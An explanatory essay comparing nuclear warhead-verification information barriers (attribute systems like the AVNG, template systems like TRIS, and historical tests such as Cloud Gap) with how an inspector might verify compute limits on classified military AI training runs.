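# Information barriers from warhead dismantlement verification applied to classified AI training

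## The problem of checking a secret training run

An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes in a secret measurement and outputs only an agreed answer, usually yes or no. Nuclear weapon laboratories developed the idea for arms control. A state that dismantles warheads under a treaty has to convince a rival that the objects are warheads, but opening them up would reveal their design, which is among the state's most closely guarded secrets. So laboratories in several countries, including the United States, Russia, Britain and Norway, built instruments that measure the object and display only a pass or a fail.

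Military AI could raise the same problem. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size, and a military trains a model in a closed facility on data it will never show to outsiders. The other side wants to know whether the run stayed below the limit, and the military is willing to disclose only that. Could a device modeled on the warhead instruments give an answer the other side should believe?

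The host is the state that owns the warhead or data centre and has the secrets. The inspector is the party that the measurement has to convince. Papers on AI often call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier. The size of a run means its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and a compute threshold is a ceiling on that total. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP is a count of operations, whereas FLOPS is a rate, the number of operations per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵.

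In a warhead instrument, a detector records the radiation from an object in a closed container. A processor in a sealed enclosure calculates a property of the object, compares it with a figure the two states agreed on beforehand, and switches on a green or red light. The readings never leave the enclosure. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* gives "more than 2 kg of plutonium" as an example of such a figure. A property checked this way is called an attribute; the alternative is a template, a reference measurement from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. American laboratories showed Russian officials a working attribute system with a yes/no display at Los Alamos in August 2000. For a training run, records of what the chips did would replace the radiation, a total in FLOP would replace the plutonium mass, and the treaty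 limit would replace the two kilograms.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, so the question has to stay fixed. Otherwise, an inspector could measure a run's total compute by asking repeatedly whether it exceeded a limit and changing the limit each time. Suppose the inspector knows only that the run used between 10²⁰ and 10²⁸ FLOP. If each question halves the remaining range of exponents, eight answers will determine the total to within about 7 percent.

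### Classified training in 2026

No treaty today limits training compute, and secret training runs are likely to come before one does. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) discusses an American-Chinese oversight treaty as something the two countries might one day agree to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) concedes that the time for AI arms control may not have come.

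In 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon would bring together a copy of a company's model and the secret data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials first want to test how well the models perform after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Models on classified networks could previously read secret documents to answer questions but did not learn from them, whereas under the plan they would learn from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

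The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also directs the department's components to make their data centrally available for AI training and analysis (Defense One, 2026). On 1 May, the department signed agreements with seven AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) puts the number at eight. By September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had told reporters that the move from Anthropic's models to other vendors' on classified systems was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

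Michael was talking about using finished models, and using them would not count towards a limit on training compute. Only the accredited data centres would create the situation a treaty inspector would face, and so far the press has described only a plan for them.

Researchers have started to work on the inspector's side of the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment, and draws heavily on nuclear arms control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how states might use safeguards built into chips to prove facts about their military systems to one another, such as that their drones keep a human in the loop. It also considers a sensitive facility, such as a biology laboratory with dangerous data, that needs powerful chips and wants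 to assure outsiders, without revealing its work, that it is not training powerful models. Checking an intelligence agency's secret training run is nearly the same problem.

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the US laboratories that built warhead instruments, are less hopeful about the state of the art. They point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. That is a fair account of why it is hard to verify what a model will do, but counting a training run's operations is a more modest goal. It is much closer to weighing plutonium, which is much of its appeal for a treaty.

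### What the host wants to hide

The most obvious secret is the training data, which in the Pentagon's plan would include intelligence whose exposure could reveal how the military collected it. The finished model is nearly as sensitive, because it is meant to absorb that data and anyone who obtained a copy could query it as often as they liked. The code, which includes the model's architecture and training methods, is also secret. Much of it would belong to a company, so the host would be protecting commercial secrets from competitors as well as military secrets from rivals.

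Officials also treat the circumstances of AI work as secret, most clearly its scale, and this is more awkward for a treaty about quantities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story, describes a secret request for money to buy advanced chips. Current and former officials disclosed the request and said that a chip shortage was keeping the CIA and the National Security Agency from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. The White House refused to discuss it. A small number can evidently be as sensitive as a large one, because it shows a rival where the host is weak. An inspector who learned the exact compute of a run, or could count the chips in the hall, would have a fair idea of the host's scale and weaknesses.

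A rival that knows the dates of a training run can estimate when to expect a new capability, and perhaps infer which event prompted the run. If it also knows the location, it can target the data centre. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage a competitor's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. Under such a regime, states could use the data centre's address and the dates of the run to plan the sabotage.

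Finally, the host may want to hide that the run exists. The January strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, orders faster work on special initiatives listed only in classified annexes. Even ordinary contracts are slow to become public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages on the military's deals with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept had to sue to get these pages, and many were heavily redacted.

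A host that wants to keep a run's existence secret cannot ask for a certificate for that run. It could instead seek a certificate that no run in the building exceeded the limit over the past year, which would not reveal whether any run took place. The host would then have to disclose the building's location, at least to the inspector. Some of the host's demands are probably incompatible with any inspection, and the negotiators would have to identify them before the engineers started work.

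### No leak, no deception

The host demands that the inspection reveal nothing beyond the agreed answer, while the inspector demands that the answer be true even if the host tries to cheat. Either demand is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is difficult. A device that always reported compliance would leak nothing, and a full copy of the host's logs, code and data would let the inspector detect most kinds of cheating.

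The host therefore needs to satisfy itself that the device is safe and leaks no secrets, which is called certification, and the inspector needs to satisfy itself that the device works as specified and that nobody has altered it, which is called authentication. ("Warhead authentication" is the separate task of establishing that a warhead is genuine.) These needs conflict, because for certification the host would like to build the device, keep it under guard and never let it leave the facility again, and an inspector would suspect a device with that history.

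Taking the device apart together does not settle the matter either, because nobody can at present fully inspect the microscopic circuitry of a modern digital chip, as *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes in arguing for an analogue alternative. The same doubt applies to the privacy features that AI chips already have. Harack thinks that confidential computing, which lets a chip process data that outsiders cannot read, is probably good enough for commercial models. But its makers did not design it to withstand an attack by a great power, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break in.

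### Field Test 34

In the summer of 1967, the US government learned how badly the two demands conflict. Project Cloud Gap, which the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had run since 1963, was set up to test disarmament measures in practice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The United States had offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would transfer 40,000, with both sides destroying warheads to obtain the material. The United States needed to know what Soviet inspectors would learn by watching its warheads being destroyed.

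The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) is the final report on the experiment, Field Test 34. Military officers with ten days of training and some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry played the inspectors at four weapons plants. The organisers showed them 40 real weapons due for retirement, mixed with 32 fakes, and gave different teams different degrees of access. At the lowest level, a team could look at the weapons and the material that came out of them, and at the highest it could also study X-ray plates. Classification specialists followed the teams and recorded all the classified information the teams were exposed to.

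At the lowest level, the specialists counted 34 classified items revealed, and the inspectors' calls of "real" or "fake" were right 49 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss. An inspector who called everything real would have scored about 56 percent, assuming the calls were spread evenly over the weapons. At the highest level, the inspectors were right 81 percent of the time, but the specialists counted 112 classified items revealed, more than three times as many.

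The laboratory part of the test went worse for the inspectors. They used the host's laboratories to analyse uranium and plutonium from the weapons, and technicians there secretly swapped samples or doctored the equipment in 187 of 504 operations. The inspectors caught seven of these cases, mostly because a machine failed or a technician made a mistake. A team of professional scientists repeated some of the uranium work at the end and caught none. The agency concluded that inspectors must have complete control of the laboratory. An AI inspector would be in much the same position as these inspectors if a data centre's owner counted its computing operations itself.

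Classified information also leaked in ways that nobody would think to list. One team collected a minute sample of radioactive material from a work area that the plant had already cleaned, and analysis of the sample revealed classified information. *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), an internal Atomic Energy Commission memorandum written soon after the fieldwork, warned that a portable Geiger counter had exposed extremely sensitive design details, and that tools, fixtures and shipping containers revealed more. Commission staff saw no way to be sure that a weapon was real without detonating it.

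The commission's staff doubted the test's value before it began, so their pessimism deserves slightly less weight, but the agency's own figures support most of it. Those figures come from working plants not designed for foreign visitors. Both bodies believed that a purpose-built facility could protect much more classified information, and the agency thought such a facility could hide most of it if inspectors did little more than look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* sums up the official view of the time as "a difficult and possibly insurmountable problem".

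The agency's recommendations contradict each other. It recommended giving inspectors only a superficial look at the weapons, without radiation instruments, to protect the secrets, but also giving them complete access to the entire destruction process so they could be reasonably certain that the weapons were real. An information barrier is meant to avoid that choice by giving an instrument the access and keeping people from seeing its readings. The earliest such system in Yan and Glaser's survey, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, dates from 1988, two decades after the field test.

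## Attribute measurement: testing a hidden warhead for agreed properties

### A neutron count under the INF Treaty

By 1989, American inspectors were measuring radiation from Soviet warheads without any information barrier. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. The SS-25 sat in a sealed canister on a mobile launcher, and American negotiators feared that the canister could conceal an SS-20. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history of these inspections, the negotiators proposed to tell the two apart by the pattern of fast neutrons coming through the canister, which would differ because an SS-20 carried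 three warheads and an SS-25 only one.

The two sides established the patterns in the summer of 1989. Under the procedure in their *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, the inspectors picked two missiles of each type from nine that the Soviet side presented. The benchmark was a set of neutron readings at 57 points on a half-metre grid below each canister and at 16 more along its top and side. The inspectors then chose one canister of each type to be opened, to check that it held the right missile.

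On later inspections, the team compared readings at up to 14 points with the SS-25 benchmark. If every reading was within 50 percent of it, the missile counted as an SS-25. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. It also had to open one canister of the inspectors' choice, regardless of the readings.

A tolerance of 50 percent is wide, but one warhead is easy to tell from three, and after a false alarm the host had to do little more than open a canister. An inspector who has doubts about a warhead can't settle them by opening it, because the host won't allow that. The two sides also recorded and processed the INF readings together, so the Soviet Union must have judged that neutron counts from outside a canister revealed little. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Radiation detection in treaty verification* (1989), the procedure was the treaty's only verification provision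 that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons.

Inspectors later used the same detectors under the START and New START treaties, but only to confirm the host's declarations that certain objects were non-nuclear, as Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* describes. A reading no higher than the natural background reveals nothing about how a warhead works. Verifying a compute limit resembles these checks in one respect, because the inspector wants to rule out something forbidden, an oversized training run, and does not need to establish that a particular object is genuine.

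### From the detector to the lights

Confirming that an object is a warhead takes more revealing measurements. The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, involved the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material worldwide. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* explains that the two states would hand over plutonium and uranium from weapons for the agency to monitor indefinitely, even while the material was still in a classified form. The agency's ordinary instruments could measure such material well, but they would have shown its inspectors classified information. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the solution that experts from the three parties had worked on since December 1997, which they called the AVNG,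 roughly "attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays".

An operator places the closed container in a shielded chamber with two kinds of detector. The first, a germanium crystal, measures the energy of the gamma rays that reach it. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, while plutonium from power-reactor fuel has a larger share of plutonium-240. Software finds the ratio of the two isotopes by comparing the intensities of their gamma rays near 640 kiloelectronvolts (keV). These gamma rays are so close in energy that the container wall weakens them almost equally, so it barely changes the measured ratio.

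Gamma rays of about this energy also penetrate well. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, calculate that halving their number takes 5.2 millimetres of lead at 600 keV but only 0.3 millimetres at 150 keV. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, says that looking only at the band from 630 to 670 keV also helps security, because a device that processes less of the spectrum has less information to leak.

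The second detector counts neutrons. In the version Russia eventually built, it had 164 tubes of helium-3 gas in three rings, according to *Progress of the AVNG System* (2005). Atoms of plutonium-240 occasionally split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so the software can estimate the mass of plutonium-240 from how often neutrons arrive together. To calculate the total plutonium mass, it also needs the isotopic composition, which comes from the gamma measurement. One test object for the Russian device contained 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, of which 6.6 percent, or about 231 grams, was plutonium-240. Ignoring the smaller contributions of other isotopes, a device that estimated 231 grams from the neutrons and 6.6 percent from the gamma rays would divide the first by the second to get 3.5 kilograms.

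The electronics now hold two numbers that the host may regard as secret, the isotopic ratio and the mass. A comparison unit checks each against its limit and outputs a yes or a no. *The Attribute Measurement Technique* (2010) describes the last step, in which a "data barrier" passes only these yes-or-no signals to the display, usually a row of red and green lights.

The rest of the design limits the data the device can store and the commands it can receive. Its computers have no hard drives. Programs are stored in read-only memory, and measurements in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. Operators control the device only through simple switches. If someone breaks into the enclosure during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power.

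The device also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see the full readings from an unclassified object and check whether the lights agree with them. Only the power supply connects the security circuit to the measuring equipment, so the equipment cannot detect which mode it is in. This gives inspectors some reason to think it behaves the same way in both.

Hiding the readings also makes faults harder for engineers to diagnose. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where diagnostic information was available. The teams spent a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggested a private display of error codes for the host, with a barrier to assure the inspector that the host was only reading them. A sealed device that counted operations in a data centre would probably need something similar,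 since it would have to run for months rather than for one measurement.

### Los Alamos, 1999 and 2000

American engineers showed the first prototype at a Trilateral Initiative workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999. They mixed approaches, from standard IAEA software on a desktop computer to a custom microcomputer running as little code as possible, so that the other delegations could debate them. The initiative used three attributes: plutonium had to be present, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, and the mass had to exceed a limit. By late 2001 the parties had not chosen the mass limit, which they expected to depend on the particular stock of material.

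The second prototype was the centrepiece of the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration in August 2000, where Russian officials saw a working attribute system. It used the same two types of detector but tested six attributes.

| Attribute | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Several characteristic gamma lines stand out from the background by five standard deviations |
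| Isotopic ratio | Less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams of plutonium |
| Age | Plutonium dates from before 1 January 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | The neutron and gamma tests do not both indicate oxide |
| Symmetry | None of eight banks of neutron detectors differs from their average by more than 15 percent |

The hosts first measured two unclassified objects in open mode: an asymmetric stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode to measure a classified pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. Afterwards, the Russian delegation chose the oxide to be measured again in secure mode, to see whether the lights would match the earlier result. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the pit showed the declared characteristics and that the display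 released no classified information. *Confirmation of Nuclear Treaty Limited Items* (MacArthur, Hauck and Smith, 2013) notes that, as of 2013, no other attribute system had measured a classified weapon component in front of an audience without security clearances.

The designers chose the six attributes partly based on what their detectors could measure. A weapon component is metal, but no radiation measurement proves that plutonium of unknown shape is metallic, so they settled for evidence that it was not oxide. They also wanted to test for gallium, which weapon makers are publicly known to add to plutonium metal, but dropped the idea when their detectors showed no clear sign of gallium even in samples that contained it.

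### Sarov, 2009

The Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built the AVNG at Sarov. The United States paid for it, according to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), and the three parties to the Trilateral Initiative jointly produced the initial design. The device kept that initiative's three attributes, with a mass limit of 2 kilograms.

Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, notes that the Russian information barrier closely resembled the earlier American ones. Luke attributes this more to both countries protecting the same information than to their joint work. The engineers' preferences did differ. The Russians relied more on software and built a shielded room for the detectors, while the Americans had used shielded boxes.

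The demonstration took three days in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010) report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the American observers never entered the area where the device stood. They sat in a conference room with a telephone line to the operators, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To check that the video was not an old one, they handed over objects nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's video. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera.

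VNIIEF had four plutonium sources of certified mass and composition for the tests. The 3.5-kilogram source, with a ratio of 0.07, lit all three green lights. A 1-kilogram source with the same ratio correctly failed on mass, and a 1-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.25 correctly failed on both mass and ratio. A decoy containing californium and europium, which emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium, did not pass either. The operators then opened the door to the electronics room in secure mode, opened the neutron counter in the middle of a run, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the circuit breaker. Each time, the system shut down as designed.

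This test was less demanding than it might seem. The demonstration's measurements do not include the fourth source, which weighed 2 kilograms and had a ratio of 0.10. Those values were exactly at the two limits, where a wrong answer is most likely. The only object the operators measured in secure mode was the 1-kilogram source with the ratio of 0.25. They filled in a groove on its container that marked it as unclassified. So the observers never saw the device pass an object on all three attributes while the readings were hidden, and they never saw it measure a piece of a weapon.

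### Limits that give nothing away

The limit chosen for a test can itself reveal classified information. If a host agrees that its warheads will pass a test for more than 3 kilograms of plutonium, it has told the inspector that they contain more than that. The safest limit is therefore one that follows from public information. The United States had declassified the fact that every American pit containing plutonium contains at least 500 grams of it, so a 500-gram limit revealed nothing new to the Russian delegation. The age limit also revealed nothing new, because it came from an agreement between the two countries that covered plutonium produced from the beginning of 1997.

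The limit for the isotopic ratio was harder to choose. The American definition of weapons-grade plutonium is public, and the designers were free to use it. Russia treats its own definition as sensitive, and referring to it might have made it harder for Russia to accept the device. Johnson explains that, in deference to Russia, they chose a limit of 0.1, which did not refer directly to the weapons-grade definition.

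The limit also happened to leave room for measurement error. Because the gamma lines are weak, a measurement made in the time available could be off by about 10 percent. An object with a true ratio of 0.07 might read 0.077, which still passes comfortably, while reactor-grade plutonium, at about 0.25, fails by a wide margin. If the limit had been close to either material's ratio, the device would sometimes have given the wrong answer, and the negotiators would have had to decide whether they preferred to reject weapon material or accept other material.

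Johnson also requires that an attribute be open to negotiation, since two states cannot discuss a property whose existence is classified. MacArthur and colleagues add that the reason for choosing an attribute must not be sensitive either. They conclude that negotiated attributes may not give much confidence that an object is a warhead. The host probably cannot discuss the properties that would best identify one.

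Bargaining over a treaty's compute threshold might reveal what a state plans to train, even though the final number, which the treaty would state openly, would not. If one state proposed 10²⁶ FLOP and the other insisted on three times as much, the first could make a reasonable guess at what the second planned to train.

### Objects that pass without being weapons

The further a limit is from the true value, the less a pass means, as Göttsche and Kirchner point out in general terms. A 500-gram ball of plutonium metal would be less than 4 centimetres across. A plain ball slightly heavier than that would pass all six tests at Los Alamos if the plutonium was weapons-grade and dated from before 1997, even though the ball had never been part of a weapon.

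The United States has also said publicly that 4 kilograms of plutonium is, hypothetically, enough for one nuclear explosive. If a warhead contains that much, a host could recast its plutonium into seven balls that each pass the 500-gram test, and claim credit for dismantling seven warheads. Requiring more than 2 kilograms would prevent this, because the same plutonium would make only one passing object.

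The limits may be loose for reasons other than secrecy. Little has been published about why the laboratories chose their values, but Göttsche and Kirchner suggest that the 500-gram limit may have left room for undeclared shielding, which makes an object look lighter than it is. They propose developing measurements that depend less on shielding and shape, so that limits can be set closer to the real values, though only as close as the host is willing to allow.

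Even a better germanium detector would mostly measure the outer few millimetres of the object, because about 2.4 millimetres of plutonium halves the number of 600-keV gamma rays. The device uses the composition measured there to convert the neutron count into a total mass, so an object with more plutonium-240 in its core than at its surface would appear heavier than it was. The high-ratio 1-kilogram source at Sarov contained about 172 grams of plutonium-240. If a weapons-grade outer layer hid its gamma rays, simply dividing the 172 grams by 6.6 percent would give about 2.6 kilograms for the core alone, and the light for mass would turn green.

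Ordinary materials in a nuclear complex can pass some of the tests without any such trickery. Johnson considers the output of a plant that the United States was planning for taking pits apart. The plutonium would be weapons-grade, plentiful and old, and possibly metal. Only a shape test would distinguish it from an intact component, but a pit's shape is among the things a host most wants to hide. Inspectors can ask for little more than a symmetry test, which many objects would pass.

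Defenders of attribute measurement never claimed that the distinction was absolute. Johnson sums up the philosophy with the saying that whatever looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck, and Luke considers the approach "relatively adequate" for building confidence. How adequate it is depends on the treaty's aim. If the aim is to lock away plutonium, as in the Trilateral Initiative, a fake made with weapons-grade plutonium still puts that plutonium under guard. If the aim is to reduce the number of warheads, the same fake defeats the treaty, because the real warhead may still be stored elsewhere.

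Other evidence can make up part of the difference. MacArthur and colleagues recommend combining the measurements with the object's history, such as whether it came from a place where you would expect a warhead, and with continuous custody from then on.

In one way, a training run is easier to test than a warhead. A compute treaty would limit the number of operations itself, whereas plutonium mass only indicates that an object may be a warhead. A host would gain nothing by faking a small run unless it could also carry out a large one where the device could not detect it.

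### Why no treaty used them

No treaty in force has relied on an attribute system with an information barrier. When MacArthur and colleagues surveyed the field in 2013, nuclear arms reduction treaties generally counted missiles, bombers and other delivery vehicles, and inspectors used radiation detectors only to show that objects were not weapons.

The best opportunity was a storage facility at Mayak in Russia, built for plutonium from dismantled weapons. Much of the American work was originally meant for this facility, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (June 2001) specified a device for it. Russia then decided to store only plutonium that it had already converted into unclassified forms, so there was no secret shape or composition for a barrier to protect. Yan and Glaser point out that this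 decision also left inspectors unable to establish whether the plutonium had come from warheads.

The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. Five years after it began, the parties still had no legal commitment to carry it out, according to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). Elections then changed the leadership in both countries, and Shea recalls that the new administrations decided to end the effort, "call it a success, and walk away". Shea and Rockwood think the model agreement it left behind could still serve as the basis for a real one. The technical work was also unfinished, since the AVNG existed only as a specification, but the prototypes' results had not forced either government to stop.

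American and Russian laboratories completed the AVNG under a separate bilateral agreement on warhead safety and security. Luke thinks the project took much too long. Staff left and their replacements had to catch up, and budgets and policy makers outside the engineers' control caused some of the delay. The initiative that had needed the device ended seven years before it was demonstrated to an American audience. One stated purpose of the demonstration was to fulfil the contract for building the device.

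## Template matching: comparing a warhead with a reference

Attribute tests have loose limits because a host will not reveal how much plutonium its warheads contain. Template matching does not require the two sides to name a value. A device measures one warhead that both accept as genuine, keeps the readings behind the information barrier, and then checks whether other objects give the same readings. The negotiators only have to agree on how to make the comparison and how close a match has to be.

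Kane, Lemley and colleagues argue in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (2000) that template matching allows a much stricter test than attribute limits do. The inspector never sees the readings, so the device can compare them very precisely. Each type of warhead also has its own template, whereas an attribute limit has to suit every type at once. Their main example is component size. A detector behind a narrow opening could take readings along the length of the container, which would show the dimensions of the plutonium inside. A host would not write those dimensions into a treaty, but it might let a sealed device compare them with a template. Anyone building a fake would then have to reproduce the radiation at every position along the container.

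### A comparison in three numbers

Suppose a detector sorts the gamma rays from a warhead into three energy groups. Both sides accept the warhead as genuine, and the device stores its three counts as the template. It then measures each new object for the same length of time and calculates a distance from the template:

Σ(a − b)²/(a + b)

Here a is the template's count in a group, b is the new object's count in the same group, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. Radioactive decay is random, so two measurements of the same object will differ slightly. The denominator is roughly the squared difference that chance alone would produce, so an identical object should score about 1 per group.

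| Energy group | Template | Object A | A's score | Object B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 420 | 0.5 | 500 | 11.1 |
| Middle | 900 | 870 | 0.5 | 800 | 5.9 |
| High | 100 | 110 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1.5 | 1,400 | 17.0 |

With three groups, an identical object would score above 7.8 only 5 percent of the time, so the two sides might choose 7.8 as their limit. Only object A would then match, and the inspector would see only whether each object matched. Both objects produced 1,400 counts, the same as the reference warhead, so both would have passed a test of the total alone.

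With a 5 percent limit, a host that presented 100 genuine warheads could expect about five rejections, and it could not open the containers to show that the device was wrong. In *Template Measurement Approach*, Tewell (2014) lists handling such false alarms among the method's challenges. The two sides could repeat the measurement or raise the limit, but a higher limit would also make it easier for a fake to pass.

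### TRIS, CIVET and the tests at Pantex

Genuine warheads of one type also differ because of their age and small variations in their materials. Sandia National Laboratories had to allow for this in the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which it developed between 1999 and 2001. Staff at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads, had used an earlier Sandia instrument since 1994 to confirm the identity of pits in containers, with no foreign inspectors present. TRIS was meant to do the same job in front of foreign inspectors, so it had to hide the readings from them.

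TRIS has a sodium iodide detector, which measures gamma-ray energies less sharply than germanium, and it reduces the readings to counts in 17 energy groups (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001, *Trusted Radiation Identification System*). One processor handles the secret readings. During a measurement, it can send only numbered codes to another processor, which displays a fixed message for each code.

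TRIS scores an object much as in the example above, but adds an extra allowance in each group for normal variation. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) gives the allowance as 1 percent around the main plutonium-239 lines and 20 percent around a line of americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. TRIS then divides the total by roughly the number of groups and accepts the object if the result is below 4.

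These allowances can change whether an object passes. Object B scores about 5.7 per group and would fail, but with a 10 percent allowance in the low-energy group, it would score about 3.3 and pass.

The template must also stay safe between inspections, possibly for years. TRIS signs it with a cryptographic key that is generated from two random numbers, one from the host and one from the inspector, and that disappears when the power goes off, so neither side can forge a template alone. Sandia completed a second version of TRIS in 2011, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third that keeps the two separate processors.

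Sastre (1988) described Brookhaven's older system in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, and the laboratory built a prototype around a single custom circuit board in the early 1990s. CIVET used a germanium detector, so it could distinguish isotopes better than TRIS, but it also recorded more detail that had to be hidden. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, the US energy and defence departments used it on warheads and components in several exercises.

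Neither system is ideal for uranium, because other materials in a warhead easily absorb the low-energy gamma rays from uranium-235. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had been developing a different system since 1984, the Nuclear Weapons Identification System (NWIS), which later became the Nuclear Materials Identification System (NMIS). A small californium source next to the container emits neutrons and gamma rays each time one of its atoms splits. Some of the neutrons cause further fissions inside the object, and detectors record when and where the resulting radiation arrives. Software then searches a library of templates for the closest match, as Mullens, Mattingly and colleagues describe in *Automated Template Matching Method for NMIS at the Y-12 National Security Complex*.

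In a blind test, the Oak Ridge system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components, according to Yan and Glaser. *NMIS Experience for Facility-to-Facility Transfer*, by Chiang, Mattingly and colleagues, describes its use for three uranium weapon components that moved between sites in 1999. According to *Nuclear weapons identification system*, the developers considered it an advantage that small changes in an object's configuration produce large changes in the signature. Such a signature probably contains a lot of design information, and Yan and Glaser found no version of the system with an information barrier.

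A demonstration at Pantex included all three laboratories' approaches. Sandia's was a forerunner of TRIS that it tested there in 1997. Yan and Glaser credit the Pantex results to TRIS itself, but Sandia does not in its own paper. Tewell reports that the signatures of different types of warhead and component were clearly distinguishable, but that identifying an individual item was very difficult.

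One template can serve a whole type of warhead, which mostly helps a treaty. But inspectors would need tags and seals to stop a host from presenting the same warhead twice. Telling two real designs apart is also easier than detecting an object built to imitate one of them.

Russian laboratories took some part in this work. Engineers from the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics co-wrote *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) with Brookhaven, and two of the ten NMIS sets went to Russian weapon laboratories. By then, most of the research had moved to attributes. Yan and Glaser trace this shift to the plans for Mayak and to unresolved worries about how sensitive templates were. A template is a lasting record of secret information, whereas an attribute device can erase its readings after every measurement.

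### Where the first warhead comes from

A template can show only that an object matches the reference. If the host supplies a fake as the reference, the device will pass every copy of that fake and reject real warheads, however well the detector and electronics work. If object B in the example had been the reference, copies of B would have matched and the genuine warhead would have scored 17.

Kane and colleagues call template matching "critically dependent" on an authentic reference. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, leave open how to confirm that the reference is authentic, because a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Checking the reference for attributes first would help only a little, since a plain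 ball of plutonium can pass those tests.

The usual answer is to take the reference from a deployed missile. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) outline such a procedure in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. Inspectors and hosts make an unannounced visit to a missile base and select a warhead at random. Both sides accompany the warhead, under seal, to a facility where it is taken apart in a controlled area, and its pit becomes the reference. The argument is that a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence needs real warheads on them and cannot predict which one the inspectors will get.

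This argument is strong against a host that fakes all its warheads but weaker against one that fakes only some. If one deployed warhead in ten were a fake, a single random choice would produce a false reference 10 percent of the time. Inspectors could instead choose three and compare them with each other. All three would be fakes only about 0.1 percent of the time, and if only one or two were fakes, the three would not all match. But each extra choice means taking another weapon out of service and letting foreigners handle it.

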